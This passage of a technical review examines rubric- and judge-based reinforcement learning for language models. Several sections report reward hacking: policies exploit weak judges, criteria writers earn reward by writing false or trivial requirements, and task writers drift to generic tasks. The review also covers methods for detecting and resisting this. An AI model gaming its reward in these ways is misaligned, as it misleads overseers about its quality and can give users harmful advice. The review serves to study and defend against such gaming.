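where C, between 0 and 1, measures how much the writer's updates vary from rubric to rubric. They call this assumption mild because the judge and writer produce texts of similar length. However, their formula takes the judge's written reasoning as given and counts only the randomness in its final verdict, while it counts all the randomness in the writer's text. It also leaves out GRPO's subtraction of the group mean, although they train with GRPO. In the example, subtracting the mean would remove the 0.49 altogether, because no rubric is better than the average.

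Even if the assumption holds, the theorem can only support a choice of which role to train first. It compares updating the judge with updating the writer, each while the other is frozen, and doesn't compare alternating with simultaneous training. The experiment doesn't make that comparison either. Training the writer first instead of the judge lowered the average of ten test scores from 74.8 to 72.4. About 70% of that loss came from one test of precise instruction following, which fell from 41.9 to 24.4, and training the writer first did better on four of the other nine tests.

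Li and colleagues tested different block lengths in EVOLM. The policy averaged 67.9% on twelve benchmarks with blocks of 2 steps, 68.5% with 10, 68.6% with 20, 69.3% with 50 and 68.7% with 100. They attribute this to short blocks giving neither role time to settle and long ones leaving the writer training on increasingly outdated answers. The scores fit this explanation, but the two programming benchmarks, whose scores vary widely between EVOLM runs, account for about four-fifths of the gap between blocks of 2 and 50. On the other ten, the gap is 0.3 points. Training the writer to completion and then freezing it, with no alternation, gave up to 68.3%. These results are too close to identify a best block length.

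### How often fixed blocks teach nothing

To look for a more direct sign of wasted effort, Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in fixed blocks, following EVOLM, and tested checkpoints on the same 100 questions. The last column below shows the rate of advantage collapse.

| Training step | Rubrics in a valid format | Groups with equal scores |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70% | 32% |
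| 400 | 87% | 27% |
| 600 | 99% | 27% |
| 800 | 95% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 44% |

From step 500 to step 1,000, the policy's average on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0.

These rates are close to the 28% to 45% that He and colleagues measured with pass-or-fail rewards, which is surprising because a reward built from several criteria should produce fewer ties. A likely reason is that the small judge gives one score for the whole rubric instead of marking each criterion, so many answers get the same high score.

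The jump to 44% comes from a single checkpoint, and with 100 questions each rate has a standard error of 4 to 5 points. The share of valid rubrics also fell at that point, which may have contributed to the jump. The run seems to have been a weaker version of EVOLM. Li and colleagues reported that at step 1,000, 99% of their rubrics were valid and criteria averaged 112 characters, compared with 82% and 60 characters in this run. Their rubrics scored 44.4% on JudgeBench, against 32.2% for EVOLM in Chen and colleagues' paper.

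The published version of EVOLM replaces tied groups, so ties only add sampling time. Filling a batch of 64 takes about 88 questions when 27% of groups are tied, and about 114 when 44% are.

### Switching when the rewards saturate

RACE, Chen and colleagues' method, decides how to use each group's results and switches phases based on the rewards. One model serves as both policy and writer.

1. For each group of eight answers, RACE calculates the standard deviation of the scores and the share of answer pairs with nearly equal scores. If the standard deviation is above 0.03 and fewer than 70% of pairs tie, the group is informative and trains the policy.
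2. If a group fails either test, RACE measures how varied its answers are in wording and meaning. If both measures are low, the answers are too similar and RACE ignores the group.
3. If the answers do vary, RACE blames the rubric. The policy skips the group, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers go into a pool for training the writer.
4. RACE counts a group as saturated if its average score is high and its standard deviation is at most 0.06. When a running average of the saturated share reaches 40%, policy training stops and the writer trains on the stored pairs.
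5. When the writer's average reward over five steps is no more than 0.005 above that of the previous five, policy training resumes.

Suppose seven answers score 0.9 and one scores 0.8. The standard deviation of 0.033 just passes, but 21 of the 28 pairs (75%) tie, so the group fails. GRPO would have given the lowest answer a full-sized penalty for what may be noise. If 60% of the three-token sequences in the answers are distinct, above the 5% threshold, the group counts as badly scored. The policy isn't trained on it, and an answer scoring 0.9 goes into the pool with the one scoring 0.8.

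The tie rule ignores the size of the difference, so it would also discard a group in which seven answers score 1 and one scores 0. The variety rule can miss identical answers. If a group contains eight copies of an answer that repeats no three-token sequence, 12.5% of the group's three-token sequences are distinct, which is above the threshold. RACE would then treat the copies as varied and the rubric as the problem.

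The thresholds in the first step are starting values. RACE aims to leave out 20% of groups and loosens both thresholds when it leaves out more. But 24.5% of the groups in its training had exactly equal scores. If that rate held throughout, the controller would keep loosening the thresholds until it left out only these ties, from which GRPO learns nothing anyway. At the published step size, the standard deviation threshold would reach zero within about 100 of the 500 policy updates.

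RACE also adjusts the switching thresholds to target policy phases of 25 steps and writer phases of 12. Policy phases averaged 27.0 steps in the first half of training and 21.4 in the second, while writer phases stayed near 12. A writer phase can't end before its eleventh step, because the comparison in the last rule needs ten steps of history. In practice, the schedule looked much like fixed blocks with less time for the writer.

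### Whether the timing explains the gain

RACE averaged 73.0% on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for EVOLM. Chen and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the method. The last column gives the scores for the writer's rubrics.

| Version | Policy average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 73.0 | 49.2 |
| Thresholds fixed at their starting values | 72.1 | 47.1 |
| Writer trained on uniformly sampled groups | 71.4 | 47.9 |
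| Random phase lengths | 71.4 | 45.3 |
| Fixed blocks of 50, with group sorting | 71.3 | 44.3 |
| Only a filter for tied groups | 70.9 | 45.1 |
| Policy trained on every group | 70.8 | 48.7 |

On these figures, sorting the groups affects the policy at least as much as timing the phases does, while timing affects the rubrics more. But the comparison with fixed blocks also changes the writer's share of the steps, since blocks of 50 give it as many steps as the policy and RACE gives it about half as many. A fixed schedule of 25 policy steps and 12 writer steps would show whether the signal helps. When Chen and colleagues kept the signals but set targets of 10 and 5 steps, the average fell to 71.4, no better than with random phase lengths. Halving the target share of excluded groups also gave 71.4. If such small adjustments lower the average as much as removing a main component, some of the full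 method's lead may come from tuning or luck.

The comparison with EVOLM also has problems. The RACE paper describes a unified evaluation protocol, but every baseline score in its main table matches the one Li and colleagues published, and an appendix describes these results as "previously reported", whereas RACE's results come from three new runs. The main table also covers only eight of EVOLM's twelve benchmarks and leaves out HumanEval+, where EVOLM had its clearest lead over other methods. On the same eight, two EVOLM runs that changed only the age of the earlier answers average about 72.2, which cuts RACE's lead to 0.8 points. The run with fixed blocks and group sorting is better evidence for RACE, because Chen and colleagues trained it themselves.

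The reduction in training is clearer. RACE and EVOLM both made 500 policy updates, but RACE made 200 writer updates while EVOLM made 500. Saturation remained a problem with RACE. In about a quarter of its groups, all answers still had equal scores, and in 95.5% of those groups every answer scored at least 0.8.

### When the old rubric was wrong

RACE's writer also has a weakness that better timing can't fix. It learns from pairs that the old rubric ranked, and its reward for a new rubric is

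m_new / max(|m_old|, 0.05), limited to between −1 and 1

where m_old is the old rubric's score for its preferred answer minus its score for the other, and m_new is the same difference under the new rubric.

Suppose the old rubric gave 0.9 to a long guide to treating a baby's fever at home and 0.8 to a short answer that says to get medical care now. A new rubric that scores them 0.9 and 0.5 gets the maximum reward of 1. One that corrects the mistake, with 0.3 for the guide and 0.9 for the urgent advice, gets −1. Because the reward is capped, widening the original gap of 0.1 adds nothing, but the new rubric must keep the wrong order to get a positive reward. When the old gap was below 0.05, the writer has to widen it to get the full reward, which can make a slight mistake larger.

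If all eight answers tied under the old rubric, a fixed tie-breaking rule picks one as better, and the writer is rewarded for agreeing with that arbitrary choice. Chen and colleagues report that only 5.2% of the pairs were near-ties, which is surprisingly few for a pool meant to collect groups whose answers the rubric couldn't separate.

EVOLM's writer can overturn an old ranking because it is rewarded for rubrics that score the later answer higher, even if the previous rubric scored it lower. RACE's writer could do the same if an independent grader re-ranked the stored pairs before each writer phase, but it would then depend on that grader's judgement.

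## Testing whether higher scores reflect better answers

RACE's criteria writer learns from rankings that may be wrong, and its reward wouldn't show if they were. Most of these systems have a similar problem. A rising reward can mean that the answers are better, that the policy has learned what the judge rewards, or that the latest criteria are easier. To tell these apart, someone has to grade the answers by a standard that training doesn't use.

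Several studies from 2026 suggest that changing the criteria can slow reward hacking but doesn't stop it. It also creates new ways to hack the reward, because a criteria writer or task writer can earn its own reward without helping the policy, while the judge usually stays the same.

### Grading the same answers twice

Mahmoud and colleagues measured hacking under fixed rubrics by having the training judge and a panel of three models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) grade the same answers. Every 25 steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check. They defined the exploitation rate as the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

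When gpt-4o-mini judged a 7-billion-parameter policy, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. Each configuration ran once, but the rate also rose on medical questions when gpt-4o-mini judged larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy isn't exploiting the judge any more than before. If the policy meets ten more criteria between two checks and the judge wrongly credits it with another five, the rate is 33%. If the policy later learns more slowly and meets only two more criteria between checks, another five errors make the rate 71%. But a separate test suggests that the weak judge did harm the policy. The HealthBench score of the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had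 lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge kept improving to the end.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, found a similar divergence. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on HealthBench conversations, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-5.4-mini. In both runs the training reward rose while a panel of three stronger models gave the answers lower scores.

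A panel that grades with the training rubric can detect mistakes in how the rubric was applied, but not whether the rubric itself is missing something. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave their panel the rubrics, it preferred the answers of the policy trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of medical prompts, even though graders without a rubric usually preferred the original model's answers. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and 9% was on being correct or leaving out things it shouldn't contain. During training, the share of content criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

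Judges working without a rubric can also disagree. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used two such judges to compare trained models with the untrained one. On medical questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%. On science questions, the figures were 1.2% and 90.3%, so whether training appeared to help or hurt depended on the judge. Both judges almost always preferred the trained model for writing, which suggests that this kind of training does not cause the same damage in every subject.

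*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true quality of the answer, plus a bias, plus random noise. Hacking then means that training raises the average bias. If this holds for both judges, subtracting one score from the other removes the true quality:

training judge's score − independent judge's score = difference in their biases + noise

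The gap widens when the policy exploits a bias that the independent judge lacks, but stays flat if both judges share the bias equally.

Panels are expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers to each question, and measured how much removing the rubric lowered the probability of those answers. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric. In each of four runs, the measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. If the criteria change, a new rubric can widen the difference even when the policy hasn't changed. Using the initial rubric throughout would avoid this. The measure also can't show whether the rubric contains the right criteria.

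### Whether changing the criteria slows the decline

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) make the closest comparison of fixed and changing criteria over a whole run. At each step, they left a random share of a question's existing criteria out of the reward and scored all 16 answers in a group on the same remaining criteria. They added no new criteria. They wanted to make any single trick a less reliable source of reward.

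Suppose one answer leads the group average by four points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of being dropped, both leads average two points. But the first lead is either four points or zero, while the second is between one and three points seven times in eight. Dropping criteria therefore adds the most noise to an advantage that depends on one criterion. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation of their results.

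Every 20 steps, the training judge (gpt-4o-mini) and an independent judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) graded answers to questions from benchmarks not used in training. The table shows the independent judge's scores for an 8-billion-parameter policy. The late averages cover steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria used at each step | Medical, best | Medical, late average | Science, best | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
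| All | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 70% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

With all the criteria, the independent judge's medical score peaked around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the independent score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Dropping 30% of the criteria reduced the fall to 18.0 points, and dropping half reduced it to 16.4, so at least three-quarters of the decline remained. Some of the decline may come from truncated answers, since every science answer reached the length limit late in the fixed-rubric run. The researchers ran each setting once.

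Early stopping would have helped more than dropping half the criteria. Dropping them raised the late science average by 7.0 points, but keeping the fixed-rubric policy from its best checkpoint would have raised it by 17.1. On medical questions, the corresponding gains were about 2 and 3 points. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of early stopping, because the best checkpoint was chosen using its test score.

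Yang, Guo and colleagues also tested POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which answers differ. Its late medical average was 27.0, compared with 28.2 for the ordinary rubric, and it scored lower at every checkpoint they compared. They suggest that answers may differ most on the criteria that the policy is learning to game. The methods of Ding and colleagues and of Guan and colleagues could have the same problem because they also reward separation between answers, although they write new criteria as well.

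After each stage of training, MetaRubric gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy fails most often and rewrites vague criteria without changing what they require. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, freezing the criteria's weights and wording lowered the accuracy score on HealthBench's hard questions by 3.2 points, from 13.0 to about 9.9. The comparison is hard to interpret because ordinary GRPO scored 10.6 without any of MetaRubric's safeguards, and a variant called Dr. GRPO scored 13.3. Fan and Yoon used one seed and compared only final scores, so the result doesn't show whether adapting the rubric reduced hacking during training.

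*When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) compares a fixed and an evolving rubric round by round. The rubrics guided changes to an agent's harness (the software and instructions around a model), while the model was not trained. With the fixed rubric, performance on new tasks fell further and further behind performance on the tasks used for tuning. The evolving rubric kept this gap smaller. The result is encouraging, but a harness has far fewer ways to adapt to a judge than a model with billions of parameters.

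None of these studies makes the most important comparison, which is to train one policy on fixed criteria and another on newly written ones, and have independent judges score both throughout training. Guan and colleagues come close, comparing fixed and changing criteria over three seeds, but they used an independent judge only at the end of training. Their learning curves use scores from the training judge.

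### How each role can raise its own reward

A policy can exploit a judge's preferences regardless of the criteria. In *SCOPE*, Kwan and colleagues tested training without the penalty for long answers. The frozen judge tended to score longer answers higher, so the Solver wrote longer and longer answers. Because its reasoning and answer shared a limited space, it began to cut its reasoning to make room. Training eventually collapsed, even though the Challenger was still writing new tasks and the Judge new rubrics. The average score on eight benchmarks ended at 32.8, compared with 37.7 for the untrained model and 43.1 for the full method.

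The task writer can also exploit its own reward, even when no answer games the judge. SCOPE's Challenger receives the most reward when the Solver averages half marks, and the usual checks require its tasks to fit the source article and to name people and things clearly. Without those checks, the Challenger drifted towards generic tasks that ignored the article but still produced middling scores. It still received its reward for difficulty while the tasks became more alike, and the Solver's average fell to 37.4, slightly below the untrained model's.

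All the versions performed similarly for the first two iterations and differed only in the third. A developer who tested the safeguards for only two iterations might have concluded that they were unnecessary.

A criteria writer can earn its reward by writing false requirements, such as recommending aspirin for a feverish child. Guan and colleagues had three people experienced with medical rubrics check the stored criteria for 20 questions after each pass through the data. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the table shows the share of criteria they judged invalid.

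| | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the validity check | 1.1% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Without it | 12.1% | 24.2% | 33.1% | 39.1% |

Of the 75 invalid criteria in the last group, 30 contained factual errors, 15 repeated other criteria, and 20 rewarded a particular style or greater length. The policy trained without the check scored below the untrained model on LLMEval-Med but still clearly beat fixed rubrics on HealthBench. The HealthBench results alone therefore gave no reason to suspect that two-fifths of the stored criteria were invalid.

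The check works well, but it is also a fixed target. It agreed with the human auditors on 78.5% of criteria. Even with the check in place, the share of invalid criteria rose on every pass, from 2 of 185 to 8 of 157. These counts are small, so a longer run is needed to see whether the rise continues. The criteria also became more repetitive, and the share that were valid, distinct and not already in the fixed rubric fell from 89% to 75%.

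Ding and colleagues tried a version of their method without the physicians' rubrics. The writer's reward for constructiveness depended on whether the policy could revise an answer to score higher under the writer's own new rubric. This is circular, because any demand that is easy to satisfy in a revision earns the writer a reward, whether or not meeting it improves the answer. The 4-billion-parameter policy's score on HealthBench's hard questions rose from 23.8% to 34.0%. On RaR-Medicine, another medical test, its score fell from 45.7% to 41.7%, and its scores on the two general tests also fell. Ding and colleagues warn that training the policy and writer together may amplify biases they share.

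A frozen judge isn't trained to pursue a reward, but its mistakes remain for the policy to find. Fan and Yoon measured one kind of mistake by taking 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and having GPT-5.5 remove everything the criterion required, leaving the general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead removed general statements and kept the required content, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. Any required content that GPT-5.5 failed to remove would make the judges look worse than they were, but the gap between the two tests is small enough to be worrying, especially for GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge.

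In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether this varies by region. The criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer only mentions that guidelines vary by region, but the judge marks the criterion as met. Adding criteria about other details wouldn't stop the judge from accepting a mention as enough, so a policy that had learned to mention topics without addressing them could score well on the new criteria too.

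MetaRubric has the judge give three scores for each criterion and uses the lowest: whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Removing these evidence checks, along with a cap on credit for answers that make unsupported claims, lowered the score on HealthBench's hard questions by 1.2 points. Because the same model gives all three scores, a judge that wrongly marks missing content as present may repeat the error in the other two scores. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a stronger judge reduces the problem. Training the judge would keep changing the reward that the policy is trained to maximize, but the judge would then need a trustworthy reward too.

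### Attacking a rubric before training

A developer can look for loopholes in a rubric before the policy finds them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a method that repeatedly attacks and repairs a rubric before training begins.

1. A language model writes a rubric for a question.
2. An attacker writes an answer designed to meet every criterion while containing a serious defect.
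3. A judge checks that the answer gets full marks. A second judge checks that the defect is real and makes the answer substantially worse.
4. If both agree, another role revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer confirms that the rubric catches the defect and keeps its other valid criteria.
5. The process continues for up to seven rounds, or until three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

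In one example, an answer correctly says that Paris is the capital of France but places it in Asia. The first rubric checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

*RubricArmor* tested its rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. The rubrics chose the better answer in 77.1% of pairs on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in a single attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. When the method wrote sample answers without trying to exploit the rubric, accuracy was 72.8%, so trying to exploit it seems to matter more than the extra work. In reinforcement learning, RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 settings across three policies. This is more persuasive than the accuracy figures, because *EVOLM* showed that a scorer can rank existing answers well and still train a weak policy.

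A repaired rubric is safer only against attacks that someone thought of. In the main experiments, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite served as attacker, second judge, repairer and reviewer, so an error it doesn't detect could pass every stage. A policy in training also tries far more answers than an attacker can in seven rounds. The test for accepting a repair is also lenient. With ten criteria of equal weight, an answer that places Paris in Asia could fail only one and score 0.9, while a sound answer that misses two minor details scores 0.8.

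Repeatedly repairing a rubric could also fill it with minor requirements. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, address this by testing which of two rubrics leads to better answers. They generate answers that satisfy each rubric and compare them, because the more direct test, training a separate policy on each rubric, would take too much compute.

A second comparison tests whether a proposed criterion is needed. The method generates good answers that violate the criterion, edits them to satisfy it, and checks whether the edits made them better. For instance, if adding the history of insulin doesn't improve a good answer about storing it, a criterion requiring that history is unnecessary. A rubric has to do well in both comparisons to be preferred. The researchers report better rubrics and better performance on later tasks. The method still needs a judge to decide which answer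 is better, and if that judge favours long answers, long lists of criteria will appear useful.

Both methods could also screen new criteria during training. Before a proposed rubric affects the reward, a developer could try to exploit it using answers from the current policy, the most relevant source of exploits, and test whether each new criterion is necessary. This would add many model calls for every question, so it would probably be practical only for a sample of questions or for occasional updates.

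### How to check a training run

For the following checks, a developer needs the starting model, the saved checkpoints and all the criteria used during the run. The checks need few resources compared with training, except for the repeated runs and the human ratings.

1. Train a control policy on fixed criteria with the same questions, judge and computing budget. Repeat both runs with at least three seeds. Without the control, an improvement says little about the value of changing the criteria.

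2. Before training, take about 100 answers that the judge credited, delete the content that earned the credit, and have the judge mark them again. If most of the credit survives, use a stronger judge or more explicit criteria.

3. Every 20 to 25 steps, grade the same few hundred held-out questions with the training judge and with at least two judges from other model families. Use one rubric that stays the same for the whole run. Scores under the latest training rubrics can't be compared over time.

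4. Have the independent judges also compare the answers with the starting model's, without a rubric and with the order of the two answers swapped in half the cases. Report the result for all pairs and separately for pairs of similar length. Matching reduces the effect of a judge's preference for long answers, but it also excludes the most bloated ones. It won't reveal everything either. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, cutting answers by 42% did almost nothing to restore their score on the physicians' criteria.

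5. After each pass through the data, have people who know the subject check the stored criteria for a sample of questions. They should count false, duplicate and trivial requirements, and note any essential requirement that has disappeared. The trend matters more than the first result, as Guan and colleagues' audit shows.

6. Test the policy on a second benchmark in the same field and on unrelated tasks. The version of Ding and colleagues' method without physicians' rubrics would have looked like a success on HealthBench alone.

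7. Set a stopping rule before training starts. One option is to stop when the independent judges' average has stayed below its best value for three checks in a row, and then keep the best checkpoint. If the average has only levelled off, stopping early costs little. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores makes the chosen checkpoint look better than it is, so a judge that had no part in the choice should grade it afterwards.

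8. Ask people to compare the final answers without knowing which model wrote them. They should rate accuracy, completeness and other qualities separately as well as giving an overall preference.

### What a human comparison can show

Guan and colleagues' human comparison shows how to interpret the last of these checks. Three annotators compared answers to 50 medical questions from the group's 8-billion-parameter policy with answers from two other policies. One was trained on changing rubrics from an untrained rubric writer of the same size, and the other on rubrics from GPT-4.1. A verdict required at least two annotators to agree, and if all three disagreed, the result counted as a tie.

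| Quality | Wins, ties and losses against the untrained writer (%) | Wins, ties and losses against GPT-4.1's rubrics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 20, 52, 28 | 36, 18, 46 |
| Factual correctness | 40, 22, 38 | 42, 14, 44 |
| Conciseness | 54, 36, 10 | 68, 18, 14 |
| Relevance | 58, 30, 12 | 62, 26, 12 |
| Safety | 16, 76, 8 | 16, 68, 16 |
| Overall | 42, 30, 28 | 48, 14, 38 |

Overall, the new policy beat the untrained writer on 21 questions, tied on 15 and lost on 14. If the two policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven among the 35 decided questions would occur about 31% of the time, so the comparison doesn't establish that people prefer the new policy overall. Its leads in conciseness (27 wins to 5) and relevance (29 to 6) are very unlikely to be due to chance. On factual correctness, the two policies were nearly even, with 20 wins and 19 losses for the new policy.

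The policies that Mahmoud and colleagues studied showed the usual signs of rubric hacking, with answers that became more complete but less concise and less relevant. Training the writer here seems to have done the reverse, which is good evidence that the HealthBench gain didn't come from padding. It also makes the 5.6-point gain harder to explain, because about three-quarters of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics rewards including something, yet the annotators found the trained writer's answers no more complete or accurate. With only 50 questions, they could easily have missed a modest improvement in either.

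A larger comparison would settle the overall preference. If the true rates are 42% wins and 28% losses, a study would need about 280 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. It should also include the policy trained on fixed rubrics, which the annotators did not compare. Both policies they compared had learned from changing criteria, so the ratings are evidence about who should write new criteria but don't show whether people would prefer either policy to one trained on fixed criteria.

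## Counting the human judgement that remains

Guan and colleagues asked people to compare finished answers, but human judgement had already shaped the training in several ways. It also shapes training in methods that their developers describe as independent of people. Li and colleagues describe EVOLM as "requiring no human annotation or external supervision", Kwan and colleagues call SCOPE data-free, and Ding and colleagues report a version of EvoRubrics that learns "without any external supervision".

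The table shows where human judgement enters these three methods. It also covers EvoRubric, by Guan and colleagues, and RLCER, Sheng and colleagues' method for questions with known answers.

| | EVOLM | EvoRubrics | EvoRubric | SCOPE | RLCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B and 8B | Qwen3-8B and 14B | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B | Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters |
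| Questions | About 271,000 from the Tulu 3 collection | 4,000 HealthBench conversations | 3,000 each for medicine, writing and science | Written by the model from Wikipedia articles, in four set types | About 17,000 in mathematics |
| Examples from a stronger model | None | Answers from DeepSeek-R1 | None | None | Solutions and rubrics from Doubao |
| Expert rubrics | None | Physicians' rubrics | Only in one comparison | None | None |
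| Known answers | None | None | None | None | For every question |
| Judge | Qwen3-1.7B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-OSS-120B, plus a copy of the starting model | Copy of the starting model | 4-billion-parameter model trained on Doubao's verdicts |
| Main tests | Twelve benchmarks, mostly with checkable answers | Two medical and two general benchmarks | Five benchmarks in the three subjects | Eight open-ended benchmarks and seven of short questions | Mathematics contests and science questions |

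### New labels and inherited judgement

None of the five methods involved collecting new human preferences for training, and EVOLM, EvoRubric and SCOPE also used no expert rubrics or answer keys in their main runs. This avoids a lot of work, since producing a set of expert rubrics can take hundreds of physicians.

All five methods inherit human judgement through their starting models. Kwan and colleagues argue that self-play is most relevant to models that have "already absorbed human-curated data" and need another source of improvement. They used Qwen3-8B, which is also the starting model for EVOLM and for the larger EvoRubrics and smaller EvoRubric runs. Li and colleagues say that language models learn a lot about evaluation from their original training text, and that reinforcement learning brings this knowledge out. If so, a criterion that rewards empathy towards a worried patient ultimately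 comes from people who wrote about or rated such replies. EVOLM still depends on that judgement, but makes it explicit and usable.

The judge model is another source of inherited human judgement. Even in the version that Ding and colleagues describe as having no external supervision, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored every answer. The questions came from HealthBench, and the policy had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers.

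The researchers' instructions are short, so they are easy to overlook. In EvoRubric, the medical prompt for the validity check requires the model to reject criteria that reward agreeing with a user's false premise. It also treats advice such as "consult a doctor" as trivial unless the question makes it critical. These are judgements about what makes a good medical answer, and they apply to every criterion in the run. The audit of stored criteria suggests that this page of instructions had a large effect.

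The wording of the criteria writer's prompt in EVOLM may matter too. Li and colleagues compared two prompts in runs that rewarded the writer only for ranking answers correctly. The policy averaged 69.5% with the main prompt and 67.6% with a prompt that asked for 5 to 10 criteria and no decisive one. That difference is about as large as the gain from training the writer at all, but it could equally be due to chance.

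### Removing the physicians' rubrics

Ding and colleagues provide the most direct test of what expert criteria contribute. The table compares four versions of their 4-billion-parameter policy. "Untrained" means the policy before it was trained on the examples from DeepSeek-R1.

| Test | Untrained | Physicians' rubrics, fixed | Full method | Without physicians' rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard (% of points) | 22.5 | 27.8 | 36.6 | 34.0 |
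| RaR-Medicine (% of points) | 56.0 | 42.2 | 60.5 | 41.7 |
| MT-Bench, first turn (out of 10) | 7.82 | 6.04 | 7.74 | 6.55 |
| MT-Bench, second turn (out of 10) | 6.82 | 4.01 | 7.11 | 4.84 |
| FollowBench (% meeting all constraints) | 47.8 | 32.5 | 53.9 | 34.5 |

Without the physicians' rubrics, the policy kept 11.5 of the 14.2 points that the full method gained on HealthBench, but it scored well below the untrained model on every other test.

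The missing human criteria may not fully explain these losses, because the policy trained on fixed physicians' rubrics lost about as much. Its whole reward came from the physicians' criteria, whereas in the full method those criteria only helped to reward the writer. They seem to have been more useful for checking the writer than for scoring the policy directly. Each version was run only once, so this explanation needs further testing.

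The policy trained without physicians' rubrics scored 6.2 points higher on HealthBench than the one trained directly on them, even though physicians wrote the test criteria. Adaptation to the shared judge may explain part of the difference.

Ding and colleagues also tested the criteria writers by putting each writer's rubrics in the prompt as advice. Answers scored 26.3% on HealthBench with the untrained writer's rubrics, 27.9% with those of the writer trained with physicians' rubrics, and 24.7% with those of the writer trained without them. The lower score fits the circularity of that last writer's reward, which it could earn without giving useful advice.

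### Starting from expert rubrics

Guan and colleagues tested whether starting with expert rubrics helps if the model will add criteria anyway. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with each kind of starting rubric, both with and without the changing criteria. The scores are HealthBench averages over three runs.

| Starting rubrics | Fixed rubrics only | With changing criteria |
|---|---|---|
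| Written by the model | 38.9 | 45.1 |
| Written by experts | 41.8 | 44.6 |

With fixed rubrics, the experts' versions added 2.9 points. With changing criteria, the policy scored 45.13 when it started from the model's own rubrics and 44.64 when it started from the experts'. The 0.49 difference is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.71 between runs that started from the model's rubrics, so the two starting points were about equally good.

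The changing criteria seem to have made up for whatever the model's first rubrics lacked. Both versions still had the same validity check, with the same human-written instructions. Physicians' criteria also determined which policy did better, so human judgement still defined success even when the experts' rubrics were not used in training. Medicine may be a favourable subject for this because guidelines and patient advice are common in the text models learn from. A company's internal standards for a good legal memo might be much harder for a model to reconstruct.

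### Adding a small set of human examples

R-Few, by Yu and colleagues, adds some human supervision to R-Zero, in which a challenger writes questions and a solver answers them.

1. The researchers take a random 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of about 232,000 questions and answers from the web. This gives about 2,300 or 11,600 examples.
2. Before writing a question, the challenger sees between zero and five of these examples. With zero, it works much as it does in R-Zero.
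3. The solver trains on both the human examples and the challenger's questions, using those it currently answers correctly 30% to 70% of the time. The human examples get extra weight.

The paper also describes a measure of how closely new questions resemble the human ones, but the formula for the challenger's reward doesn't include it.

The table gives average scores on nine mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. General-Reasoner is a model trained on the whole collection.

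| Model size | Untrained | R-Zero | R-Few, 1% | R-Few, 5% | General-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 41.9 | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 | 54.3 |
| 8 billion | 49.9 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 56.7 | 56.0 |

At 8 billion parameters, R-Few with 5% of the examples did slightly better than General-Reasoner with all of them. The smaller model still finished 3.6 points behind.

In an ablation that keeps the human examples but does not select questions by difficulty, the larger model averages about 55.3, and its lead over R-Zero falls from 3.0 points to 1.6. The human examples and a short preliminary stage that taught the challenger to follow its instructions may together account for roughly half of the lead.

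The evidence on drift comes from the questions. R-Zero's score for variety, based on distinct two-word sequences, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It then rose, but only as the questions became far longer, and longer texts contain more distinct sequences. With R-Few, variety and length stayed stable while the questions became harder. Either the examples or R-Few's other changes helped with the form of the questions, but we can't tell which because the ablations report only benchmark scores. These measures also don't show whether the answers treated as correct became less accurate over time, which would be a more serious kind of drift.

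A small set of examples can also influence what the model learns. When Yu and colleagues took all the examples from one subject, the model usually improved most in that subject, although mathematics examples helped across a broader range of subjects.

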